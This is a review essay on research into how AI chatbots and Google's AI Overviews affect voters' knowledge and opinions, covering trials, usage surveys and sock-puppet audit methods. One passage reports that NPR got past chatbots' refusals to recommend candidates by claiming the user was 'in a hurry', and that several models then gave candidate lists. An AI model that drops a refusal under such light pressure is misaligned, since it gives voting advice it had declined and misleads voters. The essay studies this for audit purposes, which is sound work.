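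Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice, and that AI advice depolarized people more if they often used AI outside the experiment.

### Detail and confidence

The answers in these experiments differed a lot in content. Epstein's answer box gave a confident verdict but almost no facts. The voice assistant made a specific claim about each candidate's policy but gave no verdict. The health summaries listed either several benefits or several harms, with brief reasons, and left out everything on the other side.

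Verdicts and details may affect people differently. The box changed votes, but it did not reliably shift people's ratings of likeability, trust and overall impression towards the favoured candidate. A single voice answer shifted all three. On a ten-point scale, the overall impression of the favoured candidate rose by 0.50 and that of the opponent fell by 0.97. A bare verdict may be enough to settle a choice that someone doesn't care about, while a specific claim gives them a reason to think better or worse of a candidate. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their candidates, in the medium, and in whether people had search results to read.

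None of these experiments varied how confident an answer sounded while keeping its facts the same. This gap matters because a third of the AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected on debate questions opened with a yes or a no. In an inexpensive test, researchers could show one balanced answer on immigration reform to some people as written, to others with "Yes" at the start, and to others with "No". Another group could read a version with a verdict but no caveats. If the opening word alone shifted attitudes, an audit that scored only the arguments in the body would underestimate the influence of such answers.

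### Chatbots against search

Other researchers have asked whether people learn as much from a chatbot as from searching. Nobody deliberately slanted the main chatbots in these trials, so the results reflect the effect of switching from search to a chatbot more than the persuasive power of a biased answer.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four political topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine. The other two topics served as a control. Everyone rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after the research.

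Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, and the effect was about the same whether people used a chatbot or search. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the average gain from research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

This is weaker evidence of equality than the title implies. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, so they could show that the tools were equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference fell within that range. The interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial found no sign of a difference, but it can't rule out a difference half as large as the average gain.

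Attitudes also shifted after people researched a topic. They agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, and the size of the shift was again similar for both tools. The chatbots' default answers did seem to move people to the left, as critics often worry, but there was no sign that they did so more than ordinary searching. Without a search group, researchers would have attributed the whole shift to the chatbots.

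In a further study with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on knowledge. This result is little evidence of how persuasive the instructed model was, because it argued for agreement with some people and for disagreement with others, and opposite effects could cancel out in the average.

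Both tools in the main trial are also out of date. The chatbots could not search the web, and the search engine had no AI summaries. Today, Google and ChatGPT both give synthesized answers.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and open-ended tasks. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a claim, such as that schools should require uniforms, before and after researching it with either search or a chatbot. Search users added 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users 2.77. Scores for the reasoning behind people's opinions were nearly identical, at 2.85 and 2.82 out of 4. About two-thirds of each group left their attitude unchanged, and only 3% of search users and 5% of chatbot users switched sides.

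The sample was only large enough to detect differences of about half a standard deviation or more. That is twice the effect of the health summaries, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the tools. The topics were also old debates, and most people have already heard the main arguments, so participants had little to learn from either tool.

According to Yu and colleagues, Melumad and Yun ran larger online and laboratory studies, with 10,462 people in total, and found that those who learned about a topic from a language model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who searched the web. The chatbot users also wrote shallower advice on the topic, and other people were less likely to adopt it. These findings are compatible with the other two trials, because a person can recognize true statements and list several arguments without understanding the subject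 well enough to advise anyone on it.

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, compared a chatbot with a document rather than with a search engine. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult the state's official voter guide, and the other half used BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide. Because the source was the same, this trial isolates the effect of format better than any comparison with the open web.

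Voters using the BallotBot chatbot answered 89% of the harder factual questions correctly, compared with 76% for voters using the guide. The two groups did equally well on easy questions, whose answers appeared early in the guide. But the quiz was open-book, and about a third of the messages sent to BallotBot were pasted quiz questions, so the scores reflect how easily voters could look up facts with each tool as much as what they learned. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a quiz they took without the chatbot or the guide.

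Ash and colleagues also report that chatbot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and interpret this as users judging their own performance better. A simpler explanation is that users gave fewer wrong answers, since the error rate on those questions also fell by more than half.

The trial found no clear effect on votes, but its estimates are too imprecise to show that there was none. Chatbot users were 1 percentage point more likely to report voting yes on the minimum wage, and 9 points more likely on both rent control and criminal penalties. With only 218 to 262 voters per measure, the margins of error were between 11 and 13 points. For rent control, the data fit an effect of 10 points, enough to decide many referendums, better than no effect. The estimate for turnout on the assigned measure is more precise, showing a fall of 0.7 points with a margin of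 error of about 4.5.

### Answers nobody slanted on purpose

People who ask an answer engine about politics mostly get its default answer, not one that a researcher has told it to slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether default answers can also shift opinion. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote some summaries in its default style, instructed only to act as a historian and teacher, and others with a liberal or conservative framing. All versions were factually accurate.

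After reading each summary, people gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | SD effect compared with Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

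The default summaries shifted readers' opinions about half as far as summaries with a deliberate liberal framing. This is the most direct evidence so far that an ordinary, accurate AI answer can shift political opinion, but it isn't strong. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favored no effect in each. These results are hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.14 SD. The most likely explanation is a small, real effect near the limit of what the study could detect.

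Both events were also left-wing protests, and a sympathetic summary of such a protest will tend to sound liberal. The researchers checked a wider range of events and found that GPT-4o's default framing leaned liberal there too, including for anti-union protests. But they measured only the text of those summaries, not its effect on readers. The trial also measured only the difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o leaned left or Wikipedia leaned right.

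A news release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, describes the effects as modest but able to compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Epstein's voice experiment offers some support, since six biased answers had more than twice the SD effect of one. However, the participants heard all six within minutes and knew nothing about the contest beforehand. The researchers in these trials did not follow readers over months of small nudges, and the effects might just as well fade between questions.

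*The News with ChatGPT* comes closer than most studies to combining an audit with a trial. The audit covered 592,008 news articles that a GPT-4o news search and Google News retrieved for more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. The GPT-4o search returned less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News, from slightly less partisan sources. The researchers then randomly assigned 921 people in the United States and India to receive such news in different ways.

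*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* (Jaidka and Furniturewala) gives detailed results from what appears to be a later version of the study. Participants got articles from either the GPT-4o search or Google News, either as a static list or through a chatbot. Compared with people who saw the Google News list, chatbot users gained 0.33 SD more knowledge with Google's articles and 0.41 SD more with GPT-4o's. The GPT-4o list gave no detectable advantage, so the gain came from the chatbot, not the choice of articles. Hostility between political camps didn't detectably change in any group.

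The knowledge gain probably overstates what an ordinary chatbot would achieve, because the researchers gave their chatbot the questions each participant had answered in the first survey and told it to guide people towards better answers. The result on misinformation is unclear. *The News with ChatGPT* reports that people who used GPT-4o became worse at recognizing misinformation, but the later results table lists a negative number for the GPT-4o chatbot under "susceptibility", which would mean they became better at it.

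Differences in article selection also complicate linking this audit to the trial. ChatGPT's own web search was not available for automated queries, so Jaidka and Furniturewala built a substitute from GPT-4o and a news database. On about 80 test queries, 55% of the articles from the real ChatGPT came from left-leaning outlets and 6% from right-leaning ones, compared with 72% and 22% for the substitute. When they connected GPT-4o to Microsoft's Bing instead, 35% came from left-leaning outlets and 57% from right-leaning ones. A trial that uses the substitute's articles can't measure the effect of ChatGPT's selection if the two lean so differently.

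### Do answers persuade more than rankings?

Epstein's experiments come closest to comparing a ranking with a single answer. A biased ranking had a VMP of 44.1%, and a biased answer box above balanced results had a VMP of 38.6%, which would make the ranking slightly stronger. On the preference scale, the ranking was about twice as strong. But these figures come from separate experiments. The ranking also gave people access to 30 web pages while the box gave them a few sentences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of persuasive material.

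Other studies hold only some of these things constant. Ash and colleagues used one source in two formats, but the source was an official guide that presented both sides. Jaidka and Furniturewala crossed the source of the news with its format, but they didn't assign anyone a slant. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran experiments on a custom search engine and a custom chatbot. They found that people's biased search habits can combine with tools optimized for relevance to reinforce existing beliefs, and that changing the algorithm helped more than trying to change the user. They studied how narrow the information is, not which side it favours.

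The claim that answers persuade more than rankings is therefore untested. Testing it requires a trial that varies format and slant independently, known as a 2 by 2 design. For a referendum on rent control, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four groups. Two groups would see ranked results, slanted towards yes for one and towards no for the other. The other two would read a single answer with the same slants. Everyone would then rate the proposal on a seven-point scale. With invented numbers, the averages might be:

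| Format | Slanted towards yes | Slanted towards no | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked results | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| One answer | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

The gap in each row is the effect of slant in that format. The quantity of interest is the difference between the gaps:

(4.5 − 3.7) − (4.3 − 3.9) = 0.4

A positive number means that the answer was more persuasive, and zero means that the format made no difference. Subtracting the result for the group with the opposite slant removes any shift unrelated to slant that is the same in both groups. For example, people who read answers might end up more favourable to rent control because prose made the proposal easier to understand. Comparing only the two groups with a yes slant would include that shift.

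It is difficult to give both formats the same slant. Suppose the researchers choose ten pages, seven for rent control and three against, and rank the supportive ones first. They then have a model write an answer from the same pages, with the arguments in the same order and proportion. But someone who opens only the top three results reads nothing against rent control, while everyone who finishes the answer also reads the arguments against it. The ranking could be more persuasive for that reason alone.

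This difference belongs in the result if the question is what happens when answers replace rankings, so researchers should let people click as they like. To find out whether prose itself is more persuasive, they would need to equalize what people read. They could pair each person in the ranking group with someone in another group, record which pages the first person opens, and have the model write an answer for the second from only those pages. Both partners would then get the same sources, although the summary would still be shorter than the pages.

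Adding a balanced ranking and a balanced answer would show whether either format shifts opinion even without a slant, as happened when Epstein's control group moved towards Gillard. The trial should also record knowledge and vote choice separately from attitude, because an answer might change more votes than a ranking and leave people knowing less about rent control.

Such a trial has to be large, because the difference between two gaps is noisier than either gap. In the health trial, readers of the two opposing summaries ended up 0.52 SD apart. If opposing rankings produced a similar gap and opposing answers produced one 50% larger, the two gaps would differ by about 0.25 SD. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 500 people in each group, or 2,000 in total. Measuring opinions beforehand could halve this number if people's opinions before and after reading correlate at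 about 0.7. Without that adjustment, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would require more than 12,000 people. A trial with 421 participants, the size of Epstein's first answer-box experiment, would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 SD.

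## How often people receive a synthesized answer on a political question

In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. Google's AI Overviews probably reach more voters, because they appear in ordinary searches without anyone asking for them, but none of the studies reviewed here measured how many people see one on a political question. Google showed an overview on 7.5% of trending political searches in one study and on 42% of volunteers' searches about all subjects in another. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in which queries the researchers counted. The results of an audit likewise apply only to queries like the ones it sends.

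### How many voters ask chatbots

In a Pew survey of 5,273 people, 8% of U.S. adults said they used AI chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to a local news article, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The article also reports that, of those who used chatbots for election information, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. This last group is about 3% of all adults.

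Other surveys have produced higher figures, mostly by asking about something broader. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* asked 1,000 adults in March 2026 about using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 56% said they never did, leaving about 44% who do. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covered news of any kind. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a poll by Change Research that asked 1,892 registered voters what they were likely to do. For Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election.

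| Survey | People | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Green | US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* | US chatbot users in the same survey | The same | 15% |
| AI Security Institute | Eligible UK voters, 2024 | Seeking information directly relevant to their vote | 13% |
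| AI Security Institute | UK chatbot users in the same survey | The same | 32% |
| caucusai | US registered voters, May 2026 | "Very" or "somewhat" likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Haner | US adults, August 2026 | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Haner | The same | Getting news from chatbots at all, even rarely | 35% |
| Verasight | US adults, March 2026 | Ever using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |

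The figure 15% appears three times in the table, with a different meaning each time. The British figure is 13% of all voters but 32% of chatbot users, so it depends on who is counted. The cut-off for frequency matters as much, since 3% of Americans often get news from chatbots and 35% do so at least rarely.

The Pew figure of 8% is the most useful for estimating exposure in an election, because Pew asked what people were doing in the last weeks of the campaign. The figure is still self-reported, though, and someone who asked a chatbot about rent control in July may not count that as getting election information.

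In the Change Research poll, 9% of voters who were undecided in the congressional race said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. If actual use in November followed this pattern, the voters whose votes were easiest to change were the least likely of the three groups to use a chatbot.

Surveys are less reliable for AI Overviews, which people see without choosing to. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported that 59% of adults said they saw such summaries often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. Another 9% weren't sure how often they saw them. She notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have noticed them more. The question covered searches on every subject, so it can't show how many people got a summary about a candidate.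 Measuring that requires a record of what Google displayed.

### AI Overviews on trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used an automated browser to record how often Google searches produced an AI Overview. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, in 19 subject categories, from a server in Virginia. Each search used a fresh browser profile with no history. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview.

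The rate depended heavily on how the query was worded. Queries that began with a question word such as "how", "who" or "is" produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all others. Questions starting with "how" produced one 84% of the time, and questions starting with "did" 40%. Longer queries also produced more overviews. Among queries that were not questions, the rate was 3.4% for two-word queries and 38.7% for those with six or more words.

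Overviews appeared for 162 of 2,166 political queries (7.5%) and for 9.6% of queries on law and government. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google is making undisclosed editorial choices about when to show an overview. Google does say that it withholds overviews on sensitive subjects, although they appeared for 26.6% of health queries. But the comparison between subjects doesn't adjust for wording. If most trending political queries are politicians' names, they would produce few overviews even if Google treated politics like any other subject. A better test would compare political and non-political queries of the same length and form.

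We can therefore infer little from the 7.5% about how often a voter who types a full question gets a synthesized answer. Grossman and colleagues easily collected AI Overviews on questions such as whether immigration laws should be reformed.

The rate also changed with the news. It was 32.1% on 2 April, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission. Sampling a single day could badly mislead an auditor, and election day may be similarly unusual.

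The search results below an overview often did not include the sources it cited. The top ten results included only 48.0% of cited domains, and 29.8% were missing from the first page entirely. The rest appeared lower on the first page.

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims they checked lacked support. This total includes claims that no cited page mentioned (7.0%), claims that a cited page contradicted (2.7%), and claims on which the cited pages disagreed (1.4%). The true figure could be lower, because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. In political overviews, about 6% of claims were unsupported, which is below the average for all overviews. A slant in political overviews would therefore have to come mostly from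 which supported claims they include.

### Why another study saw overviews three times as often

Agarwal and Sen recorded the searches of ordinary users in January and February 2026 and found that 42% triggered an AI Overview. Overviews can't have become more common between the two studies, because the study with the lower rate came second.

The most likely explanation is the mix of queries. Trending lists show what many people are suddenly looking up, and 51% of the queries that Xu and colleagues collected were about sport. Users also search for recipes, symptoms and software problems, which rarely trend but often call for an explanation.

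No single feature of the trending queries accounts for the gap. The rate would be 17.8% without queries about sport, and 21.0% without two-word queries, which made up 41% of the sample. Questions made up 7.6%, and if nothing else changed, that share would have to rise to about 59% to bring the overall rate to 42%. Ordinary searches probably differ from trending ones in several of these ways.

The studies also differed in that Agarwal and Sen's participants used their own copies of Chrome, with their histories, while the automated browser had no history. Neither study tested whether Google shows more overviews to users it has data about.

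A third study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found a rate of about 18% in the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These were also ordinary searches, so much of the difference from 42% may reflect Google's expansion of overviews over the following ten months. But the panel was designed to represent the country, while Agarwal and Sen recruited active Chrome users from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies.

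### Choosing queries for an audit

An auditor who wants to know what voters are told needs the queries voters send, in roughly the proportions they send them, but no available source provides exactly that.

Trending searches are public, current and easy to collect, but they overrepresent sudden events and leave out questions that a few people ask every day, such as what a local ballot measure would do.

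Browsing panels record the actual wording of searches and how often people make them, but their size limits them. Chapekis and colleagues recorded 68,879 distinct queries in a month, of which only a handful might concern a single state's referendum. People who agree to let researchers watch their browsing may also search differently from other people, or do their more sensitive searches on another device.

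Surveys can show which subjects to cover and how much weight to give each. They are a poor source of actual queries, because few people remember what they typed.

For chatbots, researchers can ask users to donate their chat logs, which contain whole conversations with follow-up questions. Donors choose to take part and may delete political conversations first. Picking out the political ones is also harder than it looks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles County voter who photographed her ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" A search of the logs for candidates' names or policy terms would miss this question, although it is about as political as a question can be. (Claude at first declined to answer, so asking a chatbot doesn't always produce an answer either.)

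Many researchers write their own lists of test questions, which makes it easy to cover a subject evenly and repeat the audit later, but the list may reflect the researchers' interests. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI mainly on practical questions about registration, voting locations, dates and postal voting. That is a good way to find out whether voters get correct instructions, but a study of opinion would need a different list. In the Pew survey, 76% of people who used chatbots for election information asked about candidates' positions, while only 40% asked about these practical matters.

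Researchers' lists of queries also tend to raise the share of searches that return an overview. Agarwal and Sen found a rate of 42%, which they contrast with the 67% that Aral, Li and Zuo found using a curated set of queries. Lists of neutral, well-formed questions also leave out loaded ones. Someone who already opposes immigration may ask why it lowers wages, and will get a different answer from someone who asks whether it does.

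The best approach is to combine sources. An auditor could take real queries from a browsing panel, sort them by subject and form, fill gaps with written questions, and weight each group by its share of actual searches. The weights make a large difference. With the rates that Xu and colleagues found, a sample containing 7.6% questions gives an overall rate of 13.7%. If 30% of political searches were questions and the same rates applied, the overall rate would be

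0.30 × 64.7% + 0.70 × 9.5% = 26.1%

This estimate could be too high, because Google may provide overviews less often for political questions than for others. But it shows that the same system can produce a rate of 14% or 26% depending only on how people phrase their searches.

### From an overview rate to a number of voters

A rate per search is not a share of voters, because people search more than once. If each political search has a probability p of producing an overview, a person who makes n searches will see at least one with probability

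1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the Change Research poll, 62% of registered voters said they would use Google Search to learn about candidates. If each of them made ten such searches, 54% of them, or about a third of all registered voters, would see at least one overview at the 7.5% rate for trending political queries. At the 42% rate for ordinary searches, nearly all of them would. With three searches each, 13% of registered voters would see an overview at the lower rate and 50% at the higher rate.

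These estimates are mostly well above the 8% of adults who used chatbots, but they are probably too high. Some people who tell pollsters they are likely to search won't do it. The formula also treats every search as an independent draw, but some people type questions and see overviews often, while others type names and rarely see any. That variation lowers the number who see at least one. If only half of those who planned to search did so, and made three searches each at the lower rate, about 6% of registered voters would see an overview. Counting political searches per person in a browsing panel would narrow this range more than another survey would.

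### What people read when an overview appears

Agarwal and Sen's field experiment shows that people open far fewer pages when they see an overview. This matters because an overview might change little if people still read the same pages as before. They randomly assigned 1,065 Americans to three groups and followed them for up to two weeks. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For another 374, a browser extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

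More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have altered their behaviour to suit the researchers. Clicks also barely differed on searches that would not have triggered an overview, as expected if the extension affected only the overviews.

Of the searches that triggered an overview, 72% ended without a click to an outside website when the overview was visible, compared with 54% when it was hidden. This means that of every 100 such searches, about 54 would have ended without a click anyway, 18 lost their click because of the overview, and 28 still led to a website. Agarwal and Sen later summarized the effect as a 34.5% relative increase in searches without a click and a 39.8% relative decrease in clicks on ordinary results.

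Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the top results. People clicked the first result 0.12 times per search when the overview was at the top of the page, and 0.23 times when it was hidden. The ranking experiments suggest that order influences opinion mainly by affecting which pages people open. An overview weakens that influence, and its own text becomes the main thing many users could have read. However, the experiment didn't record what people read, and some who clicked nothing may have skimmed the excerpts under the links or given up.

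The top search results that people no longer open seem about as credible as the pages the overview cites. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues rated the cited sources 0.74 on average and the top three results 0.75. The average for the whole first page was only 0.62, but few users read that far down.

Overviews that appeared lower on the page had no detectable effect on clicks. Google chooses where an overview appears, so those searches may have differed from the ones with an overview at the top. Lower overviews may also influence readers without changing what they click. In the health trial by Xu, Dash and colleagues, which randomly assigned the summary's position, a summary in the middle of the page still shifted attitudes.

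Chapekis and colleagues found a similar pattern without an experiment. Their panel clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. People rarely checked the overview's sources, clicking one on only 1% of visits. The gap in clicks on search results could partly reflect the kinds of questions that trigger overviews, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for query length and form.

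Both percentages are much lower than in the experiment, perhaps because of how the researchers identified clicks. They knew which pages people had visited in March 2025 but not what Google had shown them, so they ran the searches again on 10 and 11 April. If a link had dropped out of the results by then, they would have counted a click on it as leaving Google for an unrelated site. Some searches may also have gained or lost an overview, which would obscure the difference between the two groups. The experiment is better evidence of what overviews cause, though the panel is more representative of Google users.

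Neither study reports clicks on political searches separately. Someone comparing two candidates may read more than someone checking the date of a football match, or may be satisfied with a summary of each candidate.

People assigned to AI Mode clicked the least, at 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches for people using Google as usual. This comparison probably understates the difference, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled or bypassed the extension, and those who stayed may have been the most content to read an answer without clicking any links.

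## Collecting answers with simulated users

Researchers who audit answer engines have to collect answers as the systems give them, often through simulated users, also called sock puppets, because they can't look up past answers. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that AI Overviews disappear when the user closes the page. Researchers also can't reconstruct what a chatbot would have said to a question nobody asked it at the time.

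Simulated users are good for measuring how much answers differ between kinds of users, as long as the auditor also measures random variation in the answers. They are worse at showing what real voters read, because the auditor chooses the questions. Journalists and nonprofits tested chatbots heavily before the US midterm elections of November 2026, but most of their headline figures concern factual errors and provide little information about slant.

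### The procedure and its history

A sock-puppet audit has five steps:

1. Build accounts that match in device, browser, location and language, and differ in one attribute, such as the party their history suggests.
2. For each version of that attribute, build at least two identical accounts, or twins.
3. Send the same query from every account at the same moment.
4. Repeat this with many queries.
5. Save every answer in full, with its links, the time and the account.

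If a Republican account in Texas and a Democratic account in Vermont get different answers about rent control, the cause could be the party or the state. If they ask an hour apart, it could also be a change in the news. Pairs of identical simulated users show how much answers vary when the users are the same.

The idea comes from field tests of housing discrimination, in which testers who differ in race ask a landlord about the same flat. Hagar cites a 2014 paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues for the use of accounts that differ in a single attribute, and a 2013 study of web search by Aniko Hannak and colleagues for the use of identical control accounts. Hannak and colleagues attributed differences in about 12% of Google's results to personalization. In 2018 Ronald Robertson, Epstein's former co-author, and two colleagues adapted the approach to political searches by having real participants'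 browsers run each search in a normal window and a private one, which served as the control. More recently, Damião and colleagues used 25 bots in five countries to collect answers before the European elections.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose an auditor asks an answer engine about rent control from many pairs of accounts and counts what share of the cited sources the two answers have in common. Twins share 70% on average, and accounts that differ only in party share 62%. (These numbers are invented.)

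An auditor without twins would see that 38% of the sources differ between Democrats and Republicans, and would probably blame all of it on party. But 30% differ between twins as well. That 30% is the noise floor, and personalization accounts for only the remainder:

38 − 30 = 8 percentage points

Half of the twin pairs should be Democrats and half Republicans, because the engine may be more erratic for one party than the other. The 8 points mean that the two parties get somewhat different sources, but both sets could be equally balanced newspapers. To find out whether the answers lean differently, the auditor has to score them for slant and apply the same subtraction to the scores.

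Real noise floors are often higher than this. In the simultaneous runs by Grossman and colleagues, more than half of Gemini's sources differed between twins.

With one pair of each kind, an 8-point difference would mean nothing. Suppose the overlap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points. With n independent pairs of each kind, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

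1.96 × 20 × √(2/n)

| Pairs of each kind | Estimate with 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 ± 17.5 points |
| 25 | 8 ± 11.1 points |
| 100 | 8 ± 5.5 points |
| 400 | 8 ± 2.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. An auditor needs about 50 pairs to shrink the margin to 8 points, and about 100 to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect. The pairs have to be independent. Ten answers from a Democratic account and ten from a Republican one can be combined into 100 pairs, but these contain far less information than 100 independent pairs.

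More repeats of the same few questions also won't support a claim about politics in general. Suppose the true effect of party varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. An auditor with 100 pairs of each kind would get a margin of about 10.4 points by using 20 pairs on each of five questions, and 5.9 points by using one pair on each of 100 questions. Even unlimited repeats of the five questions would leave a margin of about 8.8 points, because five questions are a small sample of everything people ask about politics. Repeats are the right choice for a study of one referendum, but a study of an engine's overall behaviour needs more questions.

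### Accounts with a history

An auditor can give a chatbot account a party only through its conversations, either by stating the party in a chat or by letting the system infer it from earlier chats and store it in user memory. The accounts' histories have to match in length, date and everything else except politics. If the Republican account has twenty earlier conversations and the Democratic one has five, a difference in their answers could come from the amount of history.

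User memory also makes it harder to repeat a question. After an account has asked about rent control ten times, its history can affect the eleventh answer, so that answer is no longer an independent sample. The auditor has to restore the account to its original state before each run or build a new account for every repeat, which makes collecting 100 pairs a lot of work.

The control account should also have a memory, but an irrelevant one. Hagar gave AI models a stored note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. Across six models, the note had no detectable effect on which sources they cited. But in one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, it shifted the sources to the right by 0.133 on Hagar's balance scale. A note identifying the user as a Republican produced a smaller average shift across the six models, 0.110. Keeping a houseplant presumably doesn't signal conservative views, so the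 Opus result was probably chance, and a few such results are likely with six models and five outcomes. An auditor who tested only Opus, with only the Republican note, could easily have reported a shift of that size as political personalization.

### Follow-up questions and refusals

A chatbot's second or third reply can be very different from its first. Shortly before the midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on a test of five chatbots in New York races by the broadcaster NPR. According to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five declined at first to recommend candidates, which is all that a one-message audit would have recorded. NPR got round most of the refusals by saying that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts,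 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI had each given lists of candidates to some of the users, and only Gemini still declined.

OpenAI objected that NPR was trying to elicit a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said that Claude framed its lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September. These are fair points about frequency, but chatbots also give voting advice when no journalist is involved. Claude also refused at first when the Los Angeles voter photographed her ballot, but it ended up advising her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

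*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) took the opposite approach to NPR's, asking 12 models a fixed list of more than 12,000 questions almost every day for about four months before the 2024 presidential election. Fortune (2025) reported a total of more than 16 million responses. The fixed list let the researchers compare models and dates cleanly, but they couldn't react to anything a model wrote.

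Auditors can get most of both by writing the follow-up messages in advance. If the chatbot declines, every account sends the same second message, and if it declines again, the same third one. The auditor then reports how many answers contain a recommendation after one, two and three messages. This still won't cover everything a real voter might try, but unlike NPR's improvised prompts, it measures the simulated user's persistence.

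Refusals belong in the results. Suppose an engine declines 40% of the questions from Republican accounts and 10% of those from Democratic ones, and the answers it does give are equally balanced. An auditor who throws out the refusals will find no difference between the parties, even though the Republican accounts get much less information. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a similar gap between languages, found in an audit commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The same questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time when asked in Spanish, compared with 14% in English.

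### Unannounced updates

Companies change their systems without telling anyone, which can mislead an auditor. If the Democratic accounts ask on Monday and the Republican ones on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like political personalization. Sending each query from all accounts at the same time prevents this. When that isn't possible, the auditor can run the accounts in random order, as Hagar did, so that an update affects both parties' accounts about equally. Hagar's software also records the model name it requested and the one it received, since a provider can change the model behind a name.

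Metaxa and Engler think one-off audits are no longer enough. Their project AI Watchman sends the same queries about hundreds of social topics every week. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, it recorded what may have been a substantial rise in refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on content related to Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion pills, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion. The rate returned to normal within a week, so a single audit during that week would have given a misleading estimate of the usual rate. The timing suggests that OpenAI adjusted its models in response to the news, but Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that it doesn't prove this.

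The IFPG audit found a similar change. Over the whole period, the engines cited social media more often than campaign websites (6% of citations versus 4.6%), but in October alone they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social media combined. Two audits run a month apart could have reached opposite but correct conclusions about which source the engines cited more.

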